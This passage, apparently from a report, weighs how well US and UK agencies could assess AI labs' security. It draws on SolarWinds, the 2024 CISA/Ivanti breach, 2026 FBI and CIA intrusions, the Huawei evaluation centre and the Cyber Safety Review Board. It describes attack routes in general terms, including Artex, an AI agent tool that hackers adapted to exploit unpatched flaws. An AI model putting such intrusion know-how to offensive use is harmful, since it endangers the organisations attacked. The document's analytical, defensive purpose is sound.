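But some people had noticed that something was wrong. In the summer of 2020, the security company Volexity responded to an attack by the same hackers on an American think tank and suspected the SolarWinds server, SecurityWeek reported. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later alleged in a lawsuit against SolarWinds that a government agency had warned the company in May 2020 that its software might be compromised. SolarWinds failed to find the cause, according to ProgramBusiness' *SEC Sues SolarWinds Over 2020 Hack Attributed to Russians*.

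The court dismissed most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*, 2024), and the warning is an allegation rather than an established fact. If it did happen, someone in the government had the most important clue seven months before FireEye published its findings, and nobody followed it to the end, which would be a failure of persistence more than of skill.

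### The firewall rule

The back door had to contact a server on the internet for instructions. Wyden asked CISA whether an ordinary firewall that blocked outgoing connections from Orion servers would have neutralised it. CISA said it would have, and that it had seen several networks with such firewalls where the back door tried to connect, failed, and did no further harm.

The NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the government's technical standards, both advise administrators to block all traffic that an organisation doesn't need. The rule was not new, and Senator Ron Wyden called firewalls "a 1990s technology". SolarWinds' chief executive told Wyden's office that the company's Orion software did not need to contact unknown servers.

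CISA agreed with the advice but had not made it compulsory. It told Wyden that requiring particular settings across many agencies with different needs would be impractical, and that some agencies might need the connections. These objections are reasonable against a single rule for every server, but weaker for a program that could do its job without the open internet. CISA also had no figures on how many agencies had divided up their internal networks, although it had long recommended this to slow intruders.

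The government's experts had the right standard, at least on this point, which counts in favour of their judgement, but they had no way of knowing who met it.

### Why the NSA did not see the hackers

By law the NSA collects intelligence only outside the United States, as Michigan Public (2021) explained after the breach. The FBI and other civilian authorities handle surveillance inside the country, and the FBI has to go to a judge first. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, described the consequences to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 March 2021 (*To Receive Testimony on United States Special Operations Command*, 2021). Foreign hackers had learned to use American internet providers, he said, and could set up on a server inside the country, do their work and take everything down before anyone could get a warrant.

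Nakasone called this a "blind spot" and said the trouble was that "we can't see all of the dots", rather than a failure to connect them. He also blamed legal barriers that discouraged companies from telling the government about attacks. He did not ask for the power to monitor domestic networks, and said the limits reflected a proper balance between privacy and security under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. He repeated in April that he was not seeking new authorities, according to Nextgov's *No Domestic Surveillance Authorities Needed, NSA Director Reiterates* (2021). Wyden opposed any expansion of domestic surveillance powers and thought mandatory basic security measures would do more good than warrantless surveillance.

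The NSA can be excused for not noticing a back door in the Treasury's network, because the law made the Treasury and CISA responsible for monitoring it. Congress had good reasons for keeping an agency that collects foreign intelligence out of that network.

The NSA's blind spot inside the United States is a weaker excuse for failing to learn of the operation from the Russian side. The SVR, a foreign spy service, ran the campaign for nearly two years. The NSA's main job is to find out what such services are planning, and no privacy law protects them. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand reminded Nakasone that in February 2020 he had spoken of understanding America's adversaries better than they understood themselves, and asked what had gone wrong. He replied that he had been talking about interference in elections. He agreed that the country needed to understand its adversaries better, then returned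 to the subject of the blind spot.

SolarWinds is only modest evidence against the NSA's knowledge of threats, because even an excellent intelligence service misses most of what its rivals keep secret, and the public seldom hears of the operations it does catch. It is better evidence about what help a lab would get from the agency. Labs can invite the NSA to test their networks, but a test lasts a few weeks, and an agency that knows a lab's weaknesses very well may still not see a Russian hacker approaching from a rented server in the lab's own state.

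### How FireEye found the back door

FireEye investigated break-ins and ran red teams for other companies. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, Mandia (2021) told Congress how the company found an intruder in its own network. In late November 2020, a security alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. People do this all the time when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's staff checked and learned that the employee had not registered a new phone.

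More than 100 people then worked on the case almost around the clock. On 8 December FireEye announced that hackers, probably working for a state, had broken in and stolen its red-team tools. It still did not know how they had entered. When the other leads ran out, its analysts took apart the whole SolarWinds platform and read the code at the level of machine instructions, which few people can do. They found the back door and named it SUNBURST. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published the technical signs of the attack the next day.

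CISA issued an emergency directive to federal agencies that same day. It also loaded FireEye's findings into EINSTEIN, which used them to detect suspicious traffic at a handful of agencies, according to Federal News Network's *How CISA limited the impact of the SolarWinds attack*. The Record reported that Mark Warner, a senior member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the intrusion would still be undetected without FireEye. Warner's claim is uncertain, especially if an agency had already been suspicious in May, but no one else had found the cause by December.

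FireEye did less well at protecting its own systems. The hackers stole the tools it used to test other organisations' security. They mainly looked for information connected with its government work, according to the German broadcaster DW, and FireEye saw no sign at first that they had taken customers' data. It may have been lucky, because a leading spy service had broken into its systems, and a firm that tests many organisations holds reports on all of their weaknesses.

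The theft did little harm. The tools imitated attacks that other hackers had already carried out. They contained no zero-days, and many were already public, as FireEye (2020) pointed out in its announcement. Schneier's *FireEye Hacked* (2020) notes that the NSA's lost tools were probably more useful to a thief, because the government builds its own weapons. FireEye also limited the harm by publishing hundreds of countermeasures when it announced the theft, so that anyone could detect or block the stolen tools. By February it had released more than 500 and had seen no sign of anyone using the tools.

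FireEye made its public announcement about two weeks after its first alert, whereas the NSA had stayed silent about its own exposed tools. The comparison is a little unfair to the NSA, because FireEye had much less to lose. It lost no access to foreign computers by publishing its countermeasures, and a company that sells investigations can even gain from describing a hard one frankly. Still, a lab benefits from a tester with an interest in telling the truth quickly.

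Private companies in general lack FireEye's skill. About 100 were victims themselves, and Mandia described companies that learned they had been breached only when the police or a business partner told them. He also asked for closer cooperation with CISA, whose capacity he thought too small, and for the NSA to take part when attacks were widespread.

Mandia also proposed a confidential system for reporting break-ins, like the one in American aviation that lets pilots and controllers report safety problems without punishment. Companies keep quiet about break-ins because they fear lawsuits and a falling share price. AI labs have the same fears and might tell an assessor more under such a system. But the public would learn less, and Mandia's company sold services to the kind of victim the plan would protect.

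### What the agencies could tell afterwards

CISA's emergency directive required agencies to look for signs of the hackers. The search depended on logs, but many agencies had kept poor ones or already deleted them, and the hackers had been inside for months before anyone started looking.

SC Media's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* reports the figures from GAO's 2022 review, which covered 24 large agencies:

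| What agencies reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Could say with confidence whether suspicious activity had occurred | 9 |
| Had networks where it "could" have occurred | 11 |
| Lacked the data to detect it | At least 6 |
| Said gaps in monitoring and logs had slowed their response | 12 |

The groups overlap, so the numbers should not be added up. The first figure matters most because fewer than half the agencies could give a firm answer either way, so the count of nine victims rests partly on incomplete records. GAO warned more than a year after the discovery that the hackers might still have hidden ways back into some networks.

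Nineteen of the agencies did not report the case as a "major incident", the category the government uses for its most serious breaches. Some said it did not fit the official definition, two said they had lost nothing, and 16 gave GAO no further explanation. This suggests that an agency's promise to report "major" breaches to a lab would be of little use unless the two had agreed beforehand on what counts as major. It does not necessarily mean that the agencies were hiding anything.

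The agencies were also slow to share what they knew. Officials at CISA and ODNI blamed legal restrictions for much of the delay, and many exchanges went by ordinary email. But GAO found that cooperation with private companies had helped, and that the government involved them more fully in its response to Chinese attacks on Microsoft's email servers a few months later.

In December 2020, the month the breach was discovered, GAO also reported that none of the 23 civilian agencies it examined had fully adopted a set of basic practices for managing the risk from technology suppliers (GAO, *Cybersecurity*, 2021). It made 145 recommendations. By May 2021, only six agencies had sent GAO an update and none of the 23 had finished carrying them out, despite wide news coverage of the SolarWinds case.

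Agencies that keep track of their suppliers know which programs they run and what each one can access, so they can cut off a compromised one sooner. Better supplier management still might not have exposed the back door, which SolarWinds itself had missed. An official who asks a lab for a list of its programs and what each can access should expect the lab to ask for the government's list too.

### Federal detection since 2020

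CISA responded mainly by moving its sensors from the edge of agencies' networks to the servers and workstations inside them. Congress gave it $650 million in 2021 to speed this up. The White House also ordered agencies to keep better logs. CISA has since retired EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated, the part of EINSTEIN that blocked traffic, but the two older parts were still running in 2024.

CISA requested $424.9 million in its 2024 budget to launch a platform called the Cyber Analytics and Data System (Federal News Network, 2023). CISA's *Cyber Analytic and Data System* describes a shared environment where analysts can search many datasets together. The aim is sensible, because a clue that seems insignificant at one agency may look alarming beside a similar clue from another.

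Much of the data from inside the agencies comes through the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme, which supplies them with monitoring tools and sends the results to a central dashboard. According to a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, CISA paid for an agency's tools for two years, and then the agency had to pay. Detection therefore depends partly on each agency's budget, which is a risk, as OPM's past spending on security shows.

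In a sign of progress, the State Department, one of the SolarWinds victims, was the first to notice Chinese hackers in Microsoft's cloud email in 2023. But the people who run the federal monitoring programme say more work is needed. In September 2026 its manager, Matt House, said the government had learned from SolarWinds that it lacked a "common operating picture", a shared view of what was happening across its networks (Starks, 2026, *What’s next for CISA's CDM program that gives cybersecurity tools to federal agencies*). His deputy, Richard Grabowski, said "We have to get faster". CISA had a three-year plan to expand a service that collects and analyses agencies' security data in one place, but it still had to hire and train people for it.

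Staff may be the harder problem. FireEye caught the SVR because someone asked an employee about a phone. On a typical day EINSTEIN 2 alone produces about 30,000 alerts, and CISA's own staff have to decide which of them are real. Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, called the agency "beleaguered". DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, reported that in October 2026 CISA published a new strategy and began a yearlong review of its services while rebuilding after staffing cuts.

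## Break-ins at CISA in 2024 and at the FBI and CIA in 2026

In January 2024 an intruder broke into a CISA system that stored security assessments of American chemical plants. This breach is the closest precedent for a state assessor losing its files on a lab, because the government had required other organisations to hand over files describing their own weaknesses. In 2026 hackers also got into systems used by the FBI, the CIA and ODNI, though the public knows much less about those breaches.

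### What the chemical plants had told the government

From 2007 to July 2023, sites with more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals had to tell the government what they held and how they stored it, as part of an anti-terrorism programme. They reported through the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT). Sites covered by the programme's security rules had to submit two more documents, which CISA (2024) described in a letter to the plants. A *security vulnerability assessment* listed the site's critical assets and its weaknesses, such as poor training or too little money. A *site security plan* set out the protections the site had or intended to add. According to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*, these included alarms, barriers and cybersecurity controls. Someone with both documents would know which parts of a plant to attack and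 which protections to expect.

CSAT also held personal details of 506,191 people whom the government had checked for links to terrorism before they could enter the most sensitive parts of a plant. That number comes from a notice the Department of Homeland Security sent to Congress in April 2024. Senator Grassley, who was investigating the breach, published it eleven months later (Grassley, 2025).

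According to the notice, much of the other information in CSAT might be publicly available. This may be true of a plant's address or main products, but it's hard to believe of the vulnerability assessments, which the government categorised as "Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information" and let only authorised users see.

### A product CISA had warned others about

The intruder came in through Ivanti Connect Secure, a device that lets staff reach an organisation's network from outside. On 10 January 2024, Ivanti disclosed two flaws in it. One let an attacker skip the login check, and the other let an administrator run any command on the device. Together they let an attacker take over the device from the internet without logging in.

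In an emergency directive issued on 19 January, *ED 24-01* (2024), CISA told civilian agencies to install Ivanti's temporary fix by the end of 22 January. According to CISA, the intrusion into CSAT began on 23 January, the day after the deadline.

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, told Grassley that the agency had "rapidly complied" with the directive on its own systems, including those the intruder reached. If so, the temporary fix may have failed. On 31 January CISA warned that some attackers had found ways around the earlier fixes, and ordered agencies to disconnect the product by 2 February. But Easterly did not say which day CISA installed the fix, so the intruder may have got in first.

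The intruder installed a *web shell*, a small program that accepts commands over the internet, on the device and used it several times over two days. A security researcher and one of CISA's suppliers alerted the agency to the problem on 25 and 26 January, and it took CSAT offline on the 26th. The government had also learned of the SolarWinds breach from outsiders. The intruder had also compromised a second system, CISA Gateway, which Grassley (2024) described as holding critical information about the country's infrastructure.

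The intruder went unnoticed for three days, a short time compared with the eleven months at OPM. CISA's warning to other agencies was also correct, so the breach is evidence about how well CISA protects the data it holds, not about how well it judges threats. An assessor can correctly tell a lab that a product is dangerous while relying on the same product to protect the lab's files.

### Whether the intruder read the files

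CISA found no sign that the intruder had got past the Ivanti device or copied any data. It had also encrypted everything in CSAT with AES-256, which nobody can break in practice without the key. CISA told the plants in its letter that the keys were "hidden from the type of access the threat actor had".

The April notice to Congress was less reassuring. CISA had found copies of the keys in the CSAT environment, although it said the system's design would have hidden them from the intruder. CISA had limited visibility into what the notice called an "antiquated" system and could not "disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence", so the lack of evidence of theft is weaker reassurance than it sounds. Theft still seems unlikely, since the intruder had only a few days to get beyond the device, find the keys and defeat the separate controls on each application.

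CISA's letter to the plants, sent two months after the notice, mentioned neither the copied keys nor the limited visibility. It said CISA had "identified" the suspicious activity and left out the people who had tipped it off. The letter did warn that someone could have seen the plants' information. But a plant manager deciding whether to rewrite a security plan would have wanted to know where the keys were, and Congress knew that before the plants did. CISA failed to be candid, though less seriously than OPM did.

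The Washington Times (2024) reported on an online briefing that CISA held in July for those affected. "We hope that our security measures worked," said Kelly Murray, the official in charge of chemical security, adding that CISA had no evidence that they had failed. She told companies to decide for themselves how much risk they faced and said CISA had no plans to publish another report.

Easterly wrote that CISA itself had assessed both systems against federal standards before running them, and then authorised them. Like the CIA's development network, CSAT had official approval even though its operators could not clearly see what happened inside it.

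CISA has not named the intruder. According to the April notice, the methods resembled those of state-backed hackers who were exploiting Ivanti devices at the time. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, linked some of that wider activity to Chinese espionage, but this is not evidence about who broke into CSAT.

### Almost five months to write to the plants

The public first heard of the breach from The Record, which reported in March 2024 that CISA had taken two systems offline. Homeland Security decided on 25 March, two months after the discovery, that the breach counted as a "major incident" and notified Congress four days later. CISA's letter to the plants is dated 20 June, almost five months after the discovery. Easterly wrote that CISA had also briefed industry groups, but did not say when.

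CISA had difficulty reaching people even then. Some of the data was more than a decade old, and emails came back because the recipients had changed jobs. CISA had no contact details for the half a million people it had vetted because it had lacked the authority to collect them, so it asked the plants to notify those people voluntarily.

A late warning may have made little difference to some chemical sites, since a plant can't move its storage tanks in five months. It would matter more to an AI lab, because a spy service might need only days to use a stolen red-team report. The lab should give the agency a contact who can be reached at night, and agree with it on a deadline for warnings, counted from when the agency suspects a breach. Homeland Security took two months to decide what kind of incident it had, which would be far too long for a lab to wait.

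Six months after plants had stopped using CSAT to report, CISA still had their submissions going back to 2007. OPM had likewise kept files on its network about people it was no longer investigating. So a lab could also ask the agency to delete its report once the lab has fixed the weaknesses, and to store the encryption keys on a separate system until then.

### The FBI's breaches in 2026

The FBI had at least three security incidents in 2026. In March, the bureau disclosed "suspicious activities" on an internal system with sensitive information about surveillance operations and investigations (Associated Press, *FBI investigating apparent hack of its key national criminal justice database*, 2026).

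In the second incident, ShinyHunters, a criminal hacking group, compromised the FBI's jobs portal and defaced its website in September. The group claimed to have stolen 2 terabytes of data, including personal information about thousands of employees and job applicants, but it had a reason to exaggerate the amount. Sabin (2026) reported in *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk* that the hackers never published the data. Former officials warned that the group could sell it or use it to target agents, some of whom work undercover.

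On 20 November CNN reported that hackers had broken into the National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country share. Officers use it during traffic stops to check whether a car is stolen or a driver is wanted. It also has records on missing people, suspected terrorists and people under protection orders. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior official in the FBI's cyber division, told Sabin that the bureau had kept this information secure for nearly 60 years.

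It is unclear whether the hackers copied the whole database, part of it or nothing. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, said only that "the matter is ongoing" when asked on 24 November who was responsible and what they had obtained (Starks, 2026, *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*). He promised to release information later through the Justice Department or Congress. Investigators often have good reasons to stay quiet, since hackers who know what the FBI has found can cover their tracks.

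A lab's security report would not be stored in a jobs portal or a crime database, so the two later breaches are weak evidence of how well the FBI would guard one. A jobs portal also has to be open to the public. Even so, ShinyHunters is the kind of attacker that a level 3 defence on RAND's scale is meant to stop, and a lab would be asking the government for advice about levels 4 and 5.

The March incident could matter more to a lab, if hackers were behind it. A lab that suspected an engineer of working for a foreign spy service would probably call the FBI, whose case file would name the engineer and describe what the engineer had access to. If that service read the file, it could warn the engineer to stop, or to copy the model weights before being arrested.

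The bureau also had fewer people to catch such spies. Sabin cites an NPR estimate from October that the FBI's 56 field offices had filled only 50 to 60 per cent of their counterintelligence positions. CISA was rebuilding after its own staffing cuts at the same time. The shortages most directly affect how much help a lab could expect, but they also affect custody, because agencies need staff to install patches and read alerts.

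### The breach of a CIA and ODNI system

On 24 November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that hackers had got into a system the CIA and ODNI use to analyse public information. The Straits Times' reprint, *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), also lists the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies maps and satellite images, as a victim. Unnamed sources said classified material was never at risk. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites a person familiar with the breach as saying that the agencies had resolved the disruption. What information the hackers saw remained unclear.

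The hackers apparently used Artex, an AI hacking tool. A Chinese engineer released it in July 2026 to help organisations test their defences, and hackers adapted it. Artex uses AI agents to carry out the steps of an attack that once needed a person. It typically tries one known flaw after another until it finds one that the target has not patched. If the hackers used it in this way, the agencies had failed to patch a known flaw, and an assessor would mark a lab down for the same failure.

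Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American company that develops hacking operations, said that the tool's users give up stealth and depth for speed. His account is consistent with the sources' claim that the exposure was limited, but doesn't prove it.

Investigators did not know at first who was responsible. One early sign pointing to China was the use of Artex, but this was weak evidence because anyone could download the tool. By early December officials were more confident, and thought hackers tied to China were most likely behind several breaches, including this one (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). Some officials and experts thought the same hackers had probably also attacked the FBI's crime database and the Agriculture Department. Nobody had yet said publicly how much damage the breaches had done.

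The official response was relaxed. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television on 22 November that breaches were frequent and that the FBI was handling its own "in the ordinary course". He had recently also become the president's acting cyber director, so he was reassuring the public about the government's security while running ODNI, one of the agencies that hackers had breached. The public learned of that breach from the press on 24 November. Clayton may have had sound reasons for not announcing it.

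### What public information can reveal

A breach of an agency's unclassified system is poor evidence of how well it protects its classified ones. Analysts who study public information need a system connected to the internet, which exposes it to foreign hackers. Agencies keep their classified networks separate from the internet, which helps against those hackers but not against insiders such as Snowden and Schulte.

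Unclassified systems can still reveal secrets. The breached system may have held commercial data sets, social media posts and satellite images. Each may be harmless alone, but commercial data can be very revealing when combined with other data. The agencies' interest in a subject can also be more sensitive than anything they read about it. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress as saying that an intruder who can see analysts' searches gets "a solid look at U.S. intelligence priorities and blind spots". There is no public evidence that the hackers saw any searches.

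An analyst preparing to assess an AI lab might look up the engineers who guard the weights, the firm that services the data centre's cooling and the owner of the building across the road. All of this is public, but a foreign service that obtained the list of searches would learn which people and places the agency considers weak points.

Some of a lab's own information could also end up on unclassified systems. The government kept thousands of pages about companies' weaknesses in CSAT, a system that outsiders could reach. The lab's engineers have to read a red team's findings to act on them, and many have no security clearance. An agency might therefore keep the secret parts of its assessment on a classified network and the list of vulnerabilities on a less protected one, although a thief would probably find the list more useful. A lab should ask about every system that will hold any version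 of the report.

### The NSANet outage

The NSA had network problems that November, but the evidence points to a botched software update rather than a break-in. Its internal classified network, NSANet, began to fail intermittently on Tuesday 17 November, and by the evening the agency had closed its headquarters to most employees. The disruption lasted three days. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, attributed it to patches for PHP, a widely used programming language. Clayton said some systems had not come back up as expected after the patching.

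Some coverage nevertheless counts the outage as a hack. Starks's article on the CIA breach lists the NSA among the security agencies that had suffered "a series of intrusions", but does not describe a break-in there. Clayton told a House committee on 18 November that the recent outages were "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack". *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites a source familiar with the situation who said the PHP explanation was correct. The *New York Times* report that revealed the CIA breach also treated the outage as a separate event and repeated officials' statements that it was not a cyberattack.

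The main reason for doubt is that Microsoft products, air travel and bank services all failed within about a week. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, thought this too much of a coincidence and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official account. His request was reasonable, since the government was explaining failures in its own systems. But the failures could have an ordinary cause. Officials said AI was uncovering software flaws that needed quick repair, and organisations that install many urgent patches at once will sometimes break things.

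The outage therefore reflects on how reliably the NSA runs its network, but it is not evidence that the agency lost any secrets. Patching slowly leaves vulnerabilities that tools like Artex can exploit, while patching in a hurry may disable an agency's own systems. For a lab worried about theft, hurried patching is much less dangerous, although three days without a working network could delay a warning the lab urgently needed.

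## What state agencies found when they tested others

An agency's own breaches are indirect evidence of how well it would judge an AI lab's security. State bodies have also done work much closer to assessing a lab. They have broken into networks with permission, examined a foreign company's software for years and investigated how spies got into a cloud provider. Later events show whether some of their findings were right.

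### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997 the Pentagon ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver to test how well it could withstand a cyberattack. An NSA red team played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. The attacks on power grids and emergency phone lines were simulated, but the team really did break into the Defense Department's networks. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) uses declassified records to describe how the team did this with ordinary equipment and hacking tools that were easy to find on the internet.

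The NSA team was inside the Pentagon's main command centre on the first day and had free access to the department's network after four days, according to SC Media's *Book ‘Dark Territory’ chronicles how NSA hacked DoD command-control systems*, which draws on a history by the journalist Fred Kaplan. Many of the computers had weak passwords or none. Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, said the defenders were "on the run by the third day" and that his side had used only about 30 per cent of what it could have.

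Briefing slides in the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* show that within weeks the NSA had given about 80 per cent of its list of the vulnerabilities it had found to the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks. The NSA expected to compile the rest by 1 August, and technical staff were already visiting military commands to brief them and help with repairs.

Soon after the red team exercise, in February 1998, intruders got into military computers across the United States. Investigators traced them to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in a briefing that the break-ins "confirmed" the exercise's findings, including the lack of an effective warning system.

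But if teenagers could break into the Pentagon's networks, doing so did not take the skill of a leading intelligence service. The leaked NSA tools are better evidence of that skill. The exercise also hardly tested the agency's judgement, since a command centre with missing passwords would fail by any standard. Judging whether a well-defended lab is secure enough is much harder.

The exercise led the Pentagon to set up its first joint command for defending networks, a forerunner of today's Cyber Command. The public learned little about the exercise for two decades. Michael Sare, who led the red team, had to file freedom of information requests to get records of his own operation released, and the National Security Archive, a private research group, posted them in 2018. A lab would want the details of its own test kept secret for at least as long, but if the result were also secret, its customers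 could not tell whether it had passed.

### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain has come closer than any other country to the kind of assessment AI labs might face. For years, a British spy agency oversaw the testing of one company's products and published a verdict on them.

British phone companies wanted to buy equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer, and the government feared that China could use it to spy or to disrupt the networks. In 2010, by agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The centre belonged to a company that Huawei indirectly owned, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). Huawei paid for the work and employed the staff, who needed a high-level British security clearance. They examined the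 equipment and its source code (the instructions written by Huawei's programmers) and reported flaws for Huawei to fix.

This meant Huawei's employees were judging their own company. In 2013 a parliamentary committee complained that Huawei was in effect policing itself and wanted GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, to take over. The government kept Huawei's staff in place, partly because they had easier access to the company's code and designers than outsiders would, but set up an oversight board in 2014. The head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came to chair the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The other members came from government and the phone companies.

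The board relied on the NCSC to review the technical competence of the centre's staff, and on the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. In 2020 the auditors had no major concerns and the NCSC found that the staff had improved, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

The board reported every year on whether the risks to national security were under control, and its verdict worsened:

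| Published | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | The centre had met its obligations |
| 2018 | "Only limited assurance" | Shortcomings in Huawei's engineering had exposed new risks |
| 2019 | Only limited assurance | No material progress on the 2018 problems, and further ones found |
| 2020 | Only limited assurance | Limited progress on repairs |

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* contains the first of these verdicts. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* contains the second, which went to the prime minister's national security adviser as formal advice.

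One problem was that the centre could not be sure the code it had inspected was the code running in British networks. Software makers write source code and then convert it, or "build" it, into the program that runs on the equipment. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that the centre could not reliably reproduce the finished program from the source code. An assessor of an AI lab could make a similar mistake by reviewing the lab's written rules, or a tidy test copy of its servers, and assuming that the lab's actual practices and servers match.

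The other main problem was the quality of the code. For example, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report*, published in March 2019, describes software for one mobile phone mast that contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, as well as 304 partial copies. Whenever somebody discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, engineers have to find and fix every affected copy. A later version of the software had far fewer copies.

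Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a law firm's summary, called this the most detailed public criticism of Huawei's security by any government up to then. The board found "serious and systematic defects" in the company's engineering but did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. Some people would have welcomed an accusation of sabotage, since relations with China were worsening and Washington was urging its allies to drop Huawei. The board had no evidence for one and did not make it, which counts in favour of its judgement.

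Huawei (2019) replied that the report confirmed there were no "backdoors" in its technology. That overstates the report's findings, because a centre that cannot match the source code to the running program cannot rule out a backdoor. A hostile state might not need one if the ordinary code had enough exploitable flaws. Huawei took the criticism of its engineering seriously and promised to spend $2 billion on improvements over several years. The board described this as a budget for activities that Huawei had yet to specify.

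The board's doubts were justified. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2020 Annual Report* (2020) states that during 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment, caused by poor code and an outdated operating system. Huawei fixed them but introduced another major problem in the process.

The reason the warning took so long is less clear. The centre had been open for almost eight years when the board first gave a verdict of limited assurance, and the board had been satisfied only two years earlier. Engineering this disorderly does not develop in two years, so the earlier verdicts were probably too generous. The staff needed time to learn a very large body of code, and the board deserves credit for changing its mind in public. But an AI lab changes its systems much faster than a telecoms company does, so an assessor that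 needed eight years to understand them would be of little use.

The verdict also did not determine Britain's policy on Huawei. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* reported in 2020 that the NCSC still thought the risks were manageable. The government had nevertheless decided that July to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027. Its stated reason was that new American sanctions would force Huawei to use unfamiliar chips, whose security the NCSC could not vouch for.

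This is the best evidence that a spy agency can help to judge a company's security competently and report the result frankly. The board published its conclusions and enough examples to support them, but not the details an attacker would need. There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to AI labs. The centre looked for flaws in products, whereas a lab's assessor would also have to judge guards, staff vetting and the habits of researchers. GCHQ also had little reason to flatter a Chinese supplier, whereas the NSA might have reason to flatter the labs because it is their customer.

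### The Cyber Safety Review Board and Microsoft

The US Cyber Safety Review Board publicly criticised one of the government's most important suppliers. President Biden created the board in 2021, after the SolarWinds breach, to investigate major cyber incidents roughly as accident investigators study plane crashes. His order gave seats to officials from the NSA, the FBI, CISA and other departments, and to experts from private companies. The board had no power to demand documents or testimony, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

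In June 2023, the State Department noticed Chinese hackers in its Microsoft email through an alert its analysts had written for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on detailed logs that Microsoft sold in a more expensive package, so customers with the cheaper one could not have set it up. The department told Microsoft, whose investigation showed that the hackers had got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. They had taken about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

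The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, published in April 2024, found that the hackers had obtained a digital key Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which show that a user has logged in. With the key, they could forge tokens for other people's accounts. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before the attack. A second mistake let the key, which was meant for consumer accounts, also work for business and government accounts. When the review was published, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

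The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Because a determined state can sometimes get past good defences, the board looked beyond the break-in itself. It asked other large cloud companies how they protected their keys and found that they had safeguards Microsoft lacked. Comparing a company with its peers is a sound way to judge it when no agreed standard exists. An assessor could do the same with AI labs, though there are fewer of them to compare and they may not want rivals to learn how they protect their weights.

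The board also faulted Microsoft's candour. In September 2023 the company published a likely explanation of how the key leaked. It later realised it had no evidence for this but did not correct the statement until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

Microsoft largely agreed with the verdict, and its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. By then, a breach in late 2023 had added to the evidence. Russia's SVR, the intelligence service behind the SolarWinds hack, had got into senior Microsoft executives' email through an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity.

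The case shows that officials and private experts can together reach a harsh, well-supported verdict on a company the government depends on. It is weaker evidence about the intelligence agencies, which supplied only some of the board's members. The board also investigated after a key had gone missing, so it knew where to look. Someone assessing a lab before any theft has to work out which of many weaknesses a spy would use.

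The board was less willing to examine the government. Biden ordered it to start with the SolarWinds hack, but it began with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used free program, and never reviewed SolarWinds. The board's chair was an official at the Department of Homeland Security, which was responsible for the sensors that had missed the Russian hackers. Officials said, correctly, that others had already studied SolarWinds closely, but the decision also spared the department an awkward investigation.

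In January 2025, on the first day of the Trump administration, Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board never finished its investigation of how Chinese hackers had got into American phone companies, and no replacement had started work by the end of 2025. OPM's inspector general could not make the agency act on its findings, but it could keep publishing them. Without members, the review board could not do even that. A lab or its customers should therefore ask how easily a government could close down an assessor whose findings it disliked.

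### The Mythos exercise

In 2026 the NSA's red teams used Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in the government's classified systems. They did so through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to the model for defensive work. The first public accounts of the results were misleading.

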